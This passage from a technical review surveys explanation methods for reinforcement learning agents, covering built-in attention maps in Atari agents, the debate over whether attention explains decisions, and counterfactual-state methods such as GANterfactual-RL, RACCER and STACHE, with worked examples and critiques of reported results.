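where l runs over the 49 locations and S is the stack of frames. They rescale G to between 0 and 1, apply a threshold, and leave visible only the pixels above it. This takes one backward pass per map.

This applies the Jacobian method to the attention score instead of a Q-value. It shows which pixels the top score is sensitive to, but not how much the top region affects the Q-values. It also leaves out all but the highest-scoring region. With the sigmoid weights in the example, it would show the centre (0.95) but not the bottom-right region (0.88).

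### Behaviours and scores of region-sensitive Rainbow

Yang and colleagues call the region highlighted by each map a gaze. In Enduro, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, one gaze stayed on the player while the other moved from object to object.

In Enduro, where the player must pass a set number of cars each day, the moving gaze usually followed cars ahead at various distances. With 13 cars left to pass, it shifted to the counter at the bottom of the screen. Once the agent had passed enough cars, it could earn no more reward until the next day. Both gazes then settled on the flags that mark a completed day, and the agent stopped driving. Shortly before the next day, while the flags were still up, the agent accelerated again, and the moving gaze was on the mountains and sky, whose colours change at dawn. In fog the gaze drifted to empty fields beside the road, and the agent sometimes hit other cars.

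Greydanus and colleagues had guessed that the mountains helped their own Enduro agent navigate. Yang and colleagues more specifically interpret the colours as a signal that new rewards are approaching, and an experimenter could test this by recolouring the sky. Yang and colleagues' other interpretations also rest on watching the agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, the moving gaze went to the far exit of a tunnel before the character came out there, which they took as a sign of planning. In Frostbite, it moved between the ice to jump on next, the igloo under construction and, once the igloo was finished, the bear guarding it.

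The countdown in Enduro is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues saw no collisions or loss of performance while the gaze was on the counter, and suggested that the map had revealed something internal that the agent's behaviour would not show. But if the gaze can leave the road without affecting the driving, it may be a poor guide to what controls the driving. The counter might matter only to the agent's estimate of the state's value. An early version of their paper described the maps as showing "the actual rationale used in inference". A later version describes them as information about what "may contribute the most to decision making", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

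Region-sensitive Rainbow scored higher than the researchers' own run of plain Rainbow in seven of eight games and tied in Pong, where both were almost perfect. The gains ranged from 2% in Enduro to 555% in Space Invaders, with 51% in Beam Rider and 233% in Seaquest. The Space Invaders figure is misleading because the researchers' plain Rainbow scored only 3,001, while the original Rainbow paper reported 18,789. The new agent's 19,670 is 5% higher than that published score. The researchers also chose between softmax and sigmoid for each game, an option that plain Rainbow doesn't have.

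### Free Lunch Saliency

A different group, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), tested the same module with a different training algorithm and did not reproduce the gains. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, they trained agents with PPO, an actor-critic method, on six games, using five random seeds for each design. They compared the region-sensitive module with two designs of their own, called Free Lunch Saliency because they were meant to provide a map without lowering the agent's score.

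Their module sits in the same place but doesn't normalise its weights. It computes them with the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and has no upper limit, so a weight can amplify a feature, and raising one region's weight doesn't lower the others. Dividing the weights by their sum lowered the average score in five of the six games, most clearly in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. The "sparse" design adds the module to the standard network. The "dense" design also replaces the convolutional layers with ones whose units each cover a small patch of the screen, which makes the maps much sharper.

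| Game | No attention | Region-sensitive module | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 583 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 605 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 3,851 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 3,943 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 1,670 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 2,562 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

The sparse agent did about as well as the agent without attention, or better, although scores varied greatly between episodes and runs (the standard deviation in Space Invaders was 13,230). The dense agent did worse in five of the six games. Because its grid is so fine, the dense network fits in a graphics card's memory only if it sums the features over all locations, which discards information about where things are. To test whether this summation lowers scores, Nikulin and colleagues added it to the sparse agent, whose scores then fell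 in every game. The dense agent's lower scores therefore come at least partly from the summation.

To draw a map, they paint each location's whole patch of the screen with a brightness proportional to the location's weight. This puts the weights in the right place, but the sparse agent's patches are so large that its maps are very coarse. They also tried moving the module to an earlier layer, where patches are smaller, which preserved the scores but made the maps less coherent.

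The sharp maps pick out small details. In Seaquest, the dense agent's map concentrated on the oxygen bar as the air ran low, and the submarine then surfaced. In Breakout, the map became bright at the end of the tunnel as soon as it was complete. The sparse agent's map stayed on the upper part of the wall even after the ball had moved away, and Nikulin and colleagues speculated that this agent has no concept of tunnelling and keeps hitting wherever it has already broken through.

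Nikulin and colleagues also compared the maps with recordings of where people looked while playing the same games, using the Atari-HEAD dataset, which holds 44 hours of play with eye tracking. One of their measures rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked, so a map unrelated to human gaze scores about 0. The sparse agent scored 1.59 in Enduro but 0.51 in Breakout. The dense agent scored 1.39 in Breakout but −0.23 in Space Invaders. They concluded that no design was a clear winner and that all of them beat chance, though the dense agent scored below chance in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man.

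It isn't clear what a high score for matching human gaze would have proved. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes human gaze as "a behavioural surrogate, not the machine's own computation". If an agent doesn't play like a human, an accurate map of it shouldn't match human gaze.

### Attention controlled by the agent's memory

In the agents above, the current frames alone determine the weights. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019), the weights also depend on the agent's memory. At each step, a recurrent layer produces four vectors called queries. The network compares each query with a description of every location on a 27 × 20 grid, and a softmax over the results gives an attention map. For each query, the agent then receives only the sum of the features weighted by this map. Summing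 discards positions, so the designers attach a position code to every location. A query can therefore retrieve what is at a certain place or where a certain kind of object is.

Over 57 games, the agent's median score was 407% of the human reference, compared with 285% for a feedforward agent without attention. It scored much lower than the feedforward agent in some games, such as Battle Zone (2% against 152%). The maps often showed what Mott and colleagues call tripwires. In Space Invaders, for example, bright spots appeared on either side of the ship, and the agent moved away when a bullet crossed one.

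They ran two tests beyond inspecting the maps. They drew an extra fish into the Seaquest frames, where and when none appears in training, and the agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. They also set to zero every attention weight below a tenth of its map's maximum, and scores in four games stayed broadly the same. This is fairly good evidence that the agents don't need the dark regions of these maps, at least at the level of a whole game, but it doesn't show that they need each bright region. The features at a location can also carry information from elsewhere, because a recurrent layer beneath the attention passes information between neighbouring locations from one step to the next.

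### The Interpretable Feature Extractor

In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) traced much of the confusion in earlier maps to the convolutional layers. Filter windows usually overlap, for example when they are 8 pixels wide and move in steps of 4. An object in an overlap shows up at several locations on the layers' output grid, and stretching that grid back over the screen shifts the bright areas away from the objects. In Mott and colleagues' Space Invaders maps, Pham and Cangelosi saw the attention on the enemies shifted to the upper left in one map and the lower left in another. Their formula gives zero shift only when the step equals the window's width, so that the windows tile the image without overlapping.

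Windows that don't overlap make learning less efficient, however, so the network has two parts. The first uses only non-overlapping windows. Two fully connected layers score each location, and a softmax turns the scores into a single map of weights, as in the 3 × 3 example. The network multiplies the features by the weights and passes the result to the second part, which uses ordinary overlapping convolutions and can rearrange the information in whatever way helps the agent learn. Since the network applies the weights before any windows overlap, each weight corresponds to a specific square of pixels.

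They built this extractor into a fast version of Rainbow and trained it for 50 million frames on each of 57 games. They also trained the unmodified fast Rainbow, a version with the same attention but overlapping windows throughout, and a version with only the non-overlapping part.

| Agent | Median, % of human | Mean, % of human |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 140 | 922 |
| Attention, overlapping windows | 146 | 955 |
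| Non-overlapping part only | 134 | 896 |
| Full extractor | 157 | 944 |

Pham and Cangelosi's table has the median and mean headings the other way round for these rows, almost certainly by mistake. As printed, the headings would give the unmodified agent a median of 922%, more than four times the 206% reported for it in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021), though that figure came from shorter training. Whichever headings are right, the full extractor scored about as well as the agents with overlapping windows, so a correctly placed map lowered scores little or not at all. The non-overlapping part alone did slightly worse than the others, as Pham and Cangelosi expected. On six games where they compared the extractor with Mott and colleagues' agent, it had a median of 1,550% against 1,513%, and a mean of 1,970% against 1,797%.

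The evidence that the maps are easier to interpret is much weaker. Pham and Cangelosi write that they can "intuitively claim" clear and accurate maps for all 57 games, and they support this with side-by-side images. They didn't measure how far the bright areas were from the objects, or ask other people to use the maps. Agents that got stuck doing nothing had blurred maps, because the screen never changed and they had nothing to learn from. The researchers had to repeat training on games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge. Each input is a stack of four frames, so a moving ball appears as a short trail.

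### Gains and costs of building the map in

The most obvious gain is speed. The agent already computes the attention weights when it chooses an action, so the map needs no extra passes, whereas a blur map needs hundreds for every frame. (Region-sensitive Rainbow still needs backward passes.) There is also no blur radius to choose and no risk that blurring creates a frame the agent has never seen. But designers still make arbitrary choices about the network, such as the number of maps, the size of the grid, and whether to use softmax or sigmoid.

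Attention maps, unlike blur maps, can also highlight an empty region that the agent is watching for something to appear. Mott and colleagues give this as a reason to build attention into the agent, and their tripwires are an example.

The main drawback is that someone has to train the agent again. An analyst who needs to know why an existing agent made a mistake gets a map of a different agent, which may play differently. In Nikulin and colleagues' tests, adding the region-sensitive module cut the Beam Rider score from 6,949 to 583, and an analyst would learn little about the stronger agent from a map of the weaker one.

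Training can also be slower and less reliable. *Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tested attention on six simulated robot tasks. A module that weights each patch separately with 1 × 1 convolutions, much like the region-sensitive module, improved learning on five tasks but worsened it on the sixth, and its attention was scattered over several areas. Restricting attention to a single oval spot, described by five numbers, worked better on every task. On the one task where speed was measured, this version processed 23% fewer training steps per second than the network without attention.

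### High weights and causes

An attention weight is applied before the layers that choose the action, so a heavily weighted region can have no effect on the choice. Suppose, in the 3 × 3 example, that every region has one feature with the value 1 and that the agent can go left or right. The next layer multiplies the centre's feature by 2 for both actions, so the centre adds 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 to both Q-values. It multiplies the bottom-right feature by 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, which adds 0.10 to the Q-value for left and subtracts 0.10 from the one for right. If the remaining regions contribute nothing, the Q-values are 1.20 for left and 1.00 for right, and the agent goes left. The centre has the largest weight and contributes most to both Q-values, but the bottom-right region determines the choice with about a third of the centre's weight.

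Researchers who study language models have argued for years about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weights of text classifiers with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The weights often failed to correlate with gradient measures, and a very different set of weights could often produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights directly and found that they are only a noisy guide to how much each input matters. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises this debate, including a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation and proposed tests for when it can serve as one.

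Those classifiers read text, but the evidence on images is similar. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention weights with gradient-based importance on 10,000 test images and found only weak agreement in most cases, though the gradient scores could be the ones at fault. *STAR* (2026) altered the internal activations of a robot-control model while it was running, and the attention maps looked nearly the same, so anyone relying on them would have missed the change. However, the weights do carry some information. *VAttnPO* (2026), a study of models that take in images and text, found that masking words with high attention to the relevant part of the image had a different effect from masking words with low attention.

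Removing the low-weight regions altogether ties the map more closely to the decision. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, trained agents that divide the screen into patches, rank them by attention, and use only the top few. The other patches can influence which ones are selected, but their contents never reach the part of the network that chooses the action. The unselected regions are therefore much safer to interpret than the dark areas of a softmax map, but selection doesn't prove that a particular patch changed the agent's action.

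## Counterfactual states: the smallest change that alters the action

A counterfactual state s′ is a state as close as possible to the original state s in which the agent chooses a′ instead of a. It shows what would make the agent act differently, which blur scores and attention weights do not. The analyst can name a′ in advance ("why didn't it jump?") or accept any action other than a.

The counterfactual state s′ also has to look like a frame the game could have produced. Noise too faint for a person to see can often change a network's output, and Olson and colleagues point out that an agent may also give a′ a high probability in an obviously fake image. An analyst would learn little about how the agent plays from either kind of image.

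One counterfactual method designed for photographs swaps regions between two images, and another fills a region with generated content. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) argued in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* that simple swaps and fillings easily break the rules of an Atari game. They also tried the Contrastive Explanations Method, which adjusts individual pixels, but despite a long search for good settings, it returned either the original frame or one covered in "snow". They therefore trained a network to generate the whole frame.

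### Separating the action from the rest of the frame

The design follows an earlier system called Fader Networks. In one use, a network compresses a photograph of a flower into a vector that keeps the shape and background but leaves out the colour. A second network redraws the photograph from the vector and a colour label, so changing the label changes the flower's colour. Olson and colleagues treat the agent's action the way Fader Networks treat the colour.

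The encoder E compresses a frame s into 16 numbers, E(s), which should contain no information about what the agent will do. The generator G redraws the frame from E(s) and the agent's action probabilities π(z), where z = A(s) is the agent's latent representation of 256 numbers. Keeping E(s) and giving G different probabilities produces a counterfactual state.

The training data come from the agent's own play, 25 million steps with a random action a fifth of the time. E and G learn to reproduce each frame by minimising the squared error

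L_AE = mean of ‖G(E(s), π(A(s))) − s‖²

This loss is not enough by itself. E(s) can carry everything needed to redraw the frame, and Olson and colleagues found that G then ignores the action probabilities. They added a third network, the discriminator D, which tries to predict the probabilities from E(s):

L_D = mean of ‖D(E(s)) − π(A(s))‖²

The encoder trains against the discriminator. Its extra loss falls as D becomes less certain:

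L_Adv = λ × mean of −H(D(E(s))), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the entropy of D's prediction. Space Invaders has six actions. If D gives one of them a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02, H is about 0.49. If D gives all six the same probability, H reaches its maximum of about 1.79. Once E has removed the information that D needs, G has to rely on π(z) for the action-related parts of the picture.

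The weight λ controls how strongly the encoder is trained to do this. A low λ leaves the counterfactual frame almost identical to the original, and a high λ distorts it. Olson and colleagues used 50 for most agents but 100 for one, to make its changes visible. They report that a fairly wide range of values gives good frames, and that a non-expert could pick one by looking at the frames. The size of the change in a counterfactual state therefore depends on both the agent and a setting chosen by eye.

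### Moving the latent point

Olson and colleagues search the agent's latent space, starting from z, to find action probabilities that the agent might plausibly produce when it prefers a′. Giving G a probability of 1 for a′ and 0 for every other action would be simpler, but the agent may never produce such an output, and G generates poor frames from inputs unlike those it trained on.

Many vectors in the agent's 256-dimensional latent space do not correspond to any believable state. Olson and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, on the agent's latent vectors z. Its encoder E_w turns z into a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1, and its decoder D_w turns that vector back into z. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, that keeps the encoded points evenly spread. A small step from one encoded state should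 then lead to another believable state. As a check, the researchers made the agent choose its actions from D_w(E_w(z)) instead of z, and its average score stayed the same.

The search solves

z_w* = argmin over z_w of ‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

The first term keeps the new point close to the original. The second term falls as the probability of a′ rises. Gradient descent starts at the original point and adjusts z_w until the two terms balance.

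Raising the probability of a′ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the second term from −0.69 to −2.30. The formula has no weight to balance the terms, so that gain of 1.61 would justify a move of up to 1.27 (the square root of 1.61). Vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the formula allows quite large moves. It also doesn't guarantee that a′ becomes the agent's most probable action, as the original version of the problem required, because it only rewards making a′ more probable.

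In the last step, D_w and π turn z_w* into action probabilities, and G generates s′ from these probabilities and the unchanged E(s). In Space Invaders, G produces the whole frame from 22 numbers, 16 from E(s) and 6 action probabilities. It produces only the current frame, although the agent sees the last four, so a counterfactual state can move an alien but cannot show it travelling in another direction. The procedure never runs the agent on s′ to check what it would do.

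### Small objects and difference highlights

Generators tend to lose small objects. Suppose 30,000 background pixels are each wrong by one brightness level out of 255, and a bullet of 8 white pixels is missing. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so the background contributes 30,000 × 1/255 ≈ 118 units of gradient and the bullet contributes 8. Training therefore mostly improves the background.

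Olson and colleagues use loss clipping to keep small errors across many pixels from outweighing a missing bullet. They replace each pixel's loss with max(loss, C), where C = 0.0001, so a pixel whose loss is below C contributes no gradient. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an error of two brightness levels gives a loss of (2/255)² ≈ 0.00006, which falls below C, while an error of three levels gives 0.00014 and still counts. G then learns to draw the bullet.

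Because many changes are hard to spot, the method also produces a highlighted version of the original frame. It takes the absolute difference between the original s and the counterfactual s′, blurs it, and adds it to s in a single colour. The result looks like a saliency map from Greydanus and colleagues, but it shows where the two frames differ, including anywhere the generator G redrew the frame badly, rather than how sensitive the agent is to each region.

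### Good and bad counterfactual frames

In Q*bert, the player's character hops around a pyramid of cubes and must change each cube's colour. In one frame, the counterfactual state shows that the agent would hop up and to the left if the cube to its upper right had already changed colour. This makes sense, since the agent gains nothing by hopping to a cube that has already changed. In Seaquest, the agent would turn the submarine round and fire if a new enemy appeared on the left. In Crazy Climber, it would climb if the enemy above it were gone.

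Another Crazy Climber example is less convincing. The climber's legs are positioned for moving sideways in the original frame and for climbing in the counterfactual state. The climbing pose probably reflects a move the climber has already begun, so it accompanies climbing without necessarily being a reason for it. G learns which frames go with which action probabilities in the agent's recorded play, so any object that tends to be present when the agent chooses a′ can appear in the counterfactual state, whether or not it causes the choice.

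The highlights also work badly in this game. The climber stays at the same height on the screen while the whole tower moves, so a small change in position highlights much of the picture.

In the most striking failure, a counterfactual frame from Seaquest contains two submarines, although no frame in the training data does. Olson and colleagues describe this as the generator's best prediction from the inputs it received. E(s) probably still held some information about where the submarine was, while the new action probabilities suggested a different place. A generator trained on squared error can lower its expected error by drawing something at both. Other frames are blurry, and the shots in Space Invaders sometimes disappear despite the clipping. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a Ms. Pac-Man frame in which the agent supposedly moves left instead of right, but Ms.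 Pac-Man is missing.

In many cases the picture doesn't change at all. For the frames they showed to people, Olson and colleagues therefore chose the alternative action a′, other than doing nothing, that required the largest move in the Wasserstein space. Each counterfactual state is still the smallest change for its a′.

The method's clearest success was in exposing an agent that could not see its own ship. Olson and colleagues trained a second Space Invaders agent with the region containing its ship masked out. The ship stays in the same place in all of this agent's counterfactual states, and with the help of these states, most participants in a user study could tell the flawed agent from the normal one. A generator that only learns associations can still reveal this kind of flaw, because an object the agent cannot see is hard to predict from its actions.

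### Retrieving a real frame

As a baseline, Olson and colleagues searched for a real frame instead of generating one, which avoids fake frames. They stored 25 million steps of the agent's play, each frame with its latent representation and the action taken. For a new state s with latent vector z, they looked at the stored frames where the agent had chosen a different action and picked the one whose latent vector was closest to z.

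These frames are realistic but often far from s. Some had an extra alien on the opposite side of the screen, some had many aliens added or removed, and in others the game had restarted. Even a very large collection covers little of the game. Space Invaders begins with 36 aliens, each of which can be alive or dead. That alone allows 2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion combinations, although a real game passes through only some of them.

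Distance in the latent space is also a poor measure of visual similarity. Two frames can have nearly the same latent vector because the agent treats them alike, even if they differ in ways it ignores. The retrieved frame can then contain many irrelevant differences, which a counterfactual state is meant to avoid. In one example from the flawed agent, the retrieved frame had the ship in a different place, which hid the flaw.

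### Actions as image domains

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) takes a simpler approach based on image translation. A translation network can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the field behind it. *GANterfactual-RL* groups frames into domains by the agent's action, so all the frames in which the agent moves left form one domain and all those in which it moves right form another. To make a counterfactual state, the network translates a frame from the domain of a into the domain of a′.

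The method uses StarGAN, in which one generator handles every pair of domains. The generator G takes a frame and a target action and outputs a new frame, G(s, a′). The discriminator has one output, D_src, that scores how real a frame looks and another, D_cls, that predicts which action the agent would take in it. Training combines three kinds of loss.

The adversarial loss makes generated frames look real. D_src learns to score real frames higher than generated ones, and G learns to raise the scores of its own frames. A gradient penalty makes training more stable by keeping D_src's scores from changing too abruptly between similar images.

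The classification loss on real frames, −log D_cls(a | s), trains D_cls to predict the agent's action. On generated frames the loss is −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′)), which trains G to produce frames that D_cls classifies as a′. This second loss falls from 1.39 to 0.11 as the probability D_cls gives a′ rises from 0.25 to 0.9.

The reconstruction loss translates the frame to a′ and back again, and compares the result with the original:

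L_rec = mean of ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

This discourages G from altering things unrelated to the action, though it penalises only changes that G can't undo. The generator minimises the sum of the three losses, with a weight of 10 on reconstruction and 1 on each of the others.

The method needs only frames and the actions the agent took in them, so it works on any agent, whereas Olson and colleagues' method needs access to the network's latent representation. But G is trained on D_cls's predictions instead of the agent's own choices, so wherever D_cls imitates the agent badly, G can produce a frame that D_cls classifies as a′ but that doesn't change the agent's action.

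The training data matter a great deal here. Successive frames are nearly identical, an agent that plays well repeats the same few routes, and it uses some actions far more than others. Huber and colleagues recorded 400,000 frames per agent, with the agent acting at random a fifth of the time. They then removed duplicates and the frames with random actions, and discarded frames from the more common actions until all actions were equally represented. This left 277,045 frames for one Pac-Man agent and only 40,580 for another.

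### Validity, proximity and sparsity

Huber and colleagues measured the quality of counterfactual states in three main ways. Validity is the share of generated states that make the agent take the intended action when they are fed back to it. The other two compare the pictures, with S standing for the number of colour values in a frame (three per pixel):

Proximity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255 × S)

Sparsity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₀ / S

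The first norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the second counts how many values changed. Higher proximity and sparsity scores are better. A full Atari frame has 160 × 210 × 3 = 100,800 colour values. Removing an alien of 100 pixels might change 300 of them by 200 levels each, which gives a proximity of 0.998 and a sparsity of 0.997. Shifting half of all the values by a single level also gives a proximity of 0.998, but a sparsity of 0.5, even though nobody would notice the change. Proximity therefore hardly distinguishes removing an alien from making an invisible change, and sparsity drops sharply for the invisible one.

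They compared the two methods on five agents. Three play Pac-Man, each trained on a different reward. One learned from the normal score, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most points, another from a reward only for eating power pills, and the third from a reward for each step survived. The other two are Olson and colleagues' normal and flawed Space Invaders agents.

| Agent | Validity, 2021 method | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, 2021 method | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL |
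|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, normal score | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Pac-Man, power pills | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Pac-Man, survival | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Proximity was between 0.992 and 0.995 for the 2021 method and between 0.995 and 0.998 for GANterfactual-RL, so every frame was close to its original by that measure.

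Picking actions at random would match the intended action 20% of the time for the Pac-Man agents, which have five actions, and 17% for the Space Invaders agents, which have six. The 2021 method does little better. Huber and colleagues suggest that this is because its losses involve the agent's action only in the latent space, so nothing ensures that the agent will choose the intended action when shown the final image. The comparison seems fair, since they used the published code and Olson is a coauthor of their paper, but the settings came from the earlier work and may not suit Pac-Man.

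When GANterfactual-RL was trained on uncleaned frames for the first Pac-Man agent, validity fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and sparsity from 0.73 to 0.50. Validity was still well above the 2021 method's 0.28. The best validity in the table, 0.70, came from Space Invaders, where the training set kept its duplicates and the actions were not balanced, so balanced data isn't always necessary.

A weakness of the test is that the agent's input shows no motion. The generators produce one frame, but the agents take four, so Huber and colleagues copied the generated frame four times. The missing motion may cause some frames to fail the test and others to pass it. Running the original frames through the same test would show how often copying a frame alone changes the action.

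Even so, in about half of GANterfactual-RL's Pac-Man frames, the agent doesn't take the action that the frame is supposed to produce. One of the paper's examples shows an agent that doesn't take the shortest route to a pill, and a counterfactual state in which the ghost is gone and the agent supposedly does. This suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost, but only if it really does turn towards the pill in the altered frame. Checking this takes a single pass through the agent's network, so an explanation tool could test every frame and discard those that fail.

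A counterfactual frame that alters the agent's action may still contain changes that did not affect the action. Growing spheres, a method for classifiers that Gajcin and Dusparic describe in their survey, removes such changes. It first finds an input that changes the output, then resets the input's features to their original values one at a time for as long as the output stays changed. The same could be done with the objects in a game frame.

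### A definition for agents

Both generation methods borrow the classifier definition of a counterfactual, changing the pixels to get a different action. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this is too narrow for reinforcement learning. They list five things that could have been different: the state's features, the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, an outside event, and the social or legal expectations placed on it. They also list three results to explain: a single action, a plan and a whole policy. This gives fifteen kinds of counterfactual, of which existing methods covered one.

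One of their examples is a self-driving taxi that takes a long route with a passenger on board. Listing the changes to its camera image that would make it turn left would not help the passenger much. A better explanation is that the taxi is on its way to pick up someone else, and would have gone straight to the destination if its goal had been to deliver this passenger. This kind of explanation needs an agent that represents goals separately. An ordinary Atari agent has only its weights and the screen, so changing its goal would mean training another agent.

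Their second argument, which also applies to Atari, is about distance. Two states that look almost the same can be many moves apart, and a single move can lead to a state that looks different. They propose that closeness should account for how long it takes to get from one state to the other, and that a counterfactual should obey the rules of the environment.

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) turns this into an algorithm. It searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from the original state x to a state where the agent chooses a′, minimising a weighted sum of three quantities. The first is the number of actions in A. The second is 1 minus the probability that the agent's own policy would take those actions, so two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The third is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses a′ after A. Because the environment may be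 random, the algorithm estimates this probability by replaying A several times. If the agent chooses a′ in eight of ten replays, the third quantity is 0.2.

The second quantity prevents one kind of misleading explanation. For example, an agent might be able to open a door with the red key but always prefer the blue one. A state in which it has the red key is easy to reach and would change its action, but would explain little about how the agent behaves.

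The algorithm builds a tree of possible futures, discards every state in which the agent doesn't choose a′, and returns the best remaining state. Every state it finds is one the game can produce, so a second submarine could never appear. Gajcin and Dusparic tested it on a 5 × 5 grid world and on Frozen Lake, a small game about crossing ice. It did better than GANterfactual-RL on both the usual measures and their own. An Atari game would be much harder to search. Ten decisions cover about two thirds of a second of play, and with six actions there are 6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million possible sequences of ten decisions. Their search ran for 300 iterations.

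Whether a counterfactual state should be reachable depends on whether the person asking will act on it. Gajcin and Dusparic often use the example of a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know what to do next and has no use for a change that nobody can make. An analyst judging a Space Invaders agent can test whether it responds to a particular alien by removing that alien, even if no sequence of moves could remove it without changing something else. A reachable state is usually worse for this test because several things will have changed.

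### Changing the action instead of the state

An analyst can also keep the state and change the action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, which does this for a simulated driver on a motorway. At each state, the algorithm saves the simulation, forces the agent to take its second-best action, and lets it follow its normal policy for a few more steps (seven in the studies, including the forced one). It then restores the saved state and continues with the action the agent preferred. The analyst sees a video of both futures, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have gone after the second-best action.

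Comparing the outcomes of the chosen action and an alternative shows what the agent gains or avoids by its choice, which a counterfactual state leaves out. The comparison doesn't show which features of the scene led to the choice. An analyst might see that the alternative ends in a collision, but the agent may have chosen its action for an unrelated reason.

The main weakness is that the method forces only one action. Amitai and colleagues first tried it on states where the agent's Q-values differed sharply between actions, since those are the states where the choice should matter most. In those states the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path, and the two videos were almost identical. They then ranked states by how far apart the two futures end, using the agent's own value estimates:

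Importance = |V(s after k steps, preferred action) − V(s after k steps, forced action)|

Atari agents would have this problem too. An agent that makes fifteen decisions a second can undo a single wrong move almost at once. Seven decisions last less than half a second. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of a single one.

Related methods extend the idea to other settings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a world model to generate the future that corresponds to the action or outcome the user expected. A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, so this could help where there is no simulator to rewind. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents whose actions are quantities, such as a dose or a steering angle. It builds on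 earlier work that looks for action sequences that differ from the original in only a few places and lead to a better result.

### Exact search

A generated frame may fail to change the action, and even if it succeeds, a smaller change might have been enough. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids both problems by searching exhaustively. It requires states made of separate variables, such as the position of a taxi and the location of its passenger. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in the numerical variables, plus 1 for each categorical variable that differs. Moving the taxi by two squares and the passenger to another stop gives a distance of 3.

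Starting from the original state, the algorithm checks the agent's action in every state at distance 1, then at distance 2, and so on. It expands only from states where the action stays the same. The first states it finds with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals, meaning no smaller change alters the action. The connected set of states with the same action as the original is the robustness region, which shows how much can change without affecting the decision.

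They applied this to a taxi agent at three stages of training. In one state, the taxi and its passenger are on the same square, so the right action is to pick the passenger up. The untrained agent drove into a wall, and its robustness region contained nine states with no apparent pattern. The half-trained and fully trained agents both picked the passenger up. Their region contained three states that differed only in the destination, and moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should under a good policy.

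In a second state, the taxi has to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained agent went the wrong way, and any change to the state altered its action, so the region contained a single state. The trained agent drove south, and the region grew to 125 states. A good agent should pick up only in specific states but drive the same way across many, so an analyst needs to know the task to interpret the size of a region.

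A robustness region also shows which variables can vary freely and which cannot, so it explains the decision more fully than a counterfactual state alone.

Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that the search grows with the size of the region and that changes to raw pixels would be hard to interpret. An Atari game's state can instead be described by separate variables, the console's 128 bytes of memory. If each byte is treated as a number, a state has up to 256 neighbours at distance 1, about 33,000 states at distance 2 and 2.8 million at distance 3. An object's position is usually stored as a number, so moving the ball by ten pixels could be a distance of about 10. So an analyst would first have to pick a few meaningful variables, such as the positions of the ball and paddle.

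### Beyond simple games

According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), by August 2026 researchers had used counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Gajcin and colleagues released EARL, a software library containing GANterfactual-RL and three versions of RACCER, and tried all four methods on a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent moves bikes between stations to prevent shortages. Its state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station.

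They had to adapt GANterfactual-RL, since the original works only on images. They chose 100 states in which the best and worst actions differed most in value, and used each method to produce a state in which the agent would act differently. All four methods succeeded in 99% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with the validity of 0.46 to 0.70 on Atari, because any change of action counted as a success here, and the agent has many actions to choose from.

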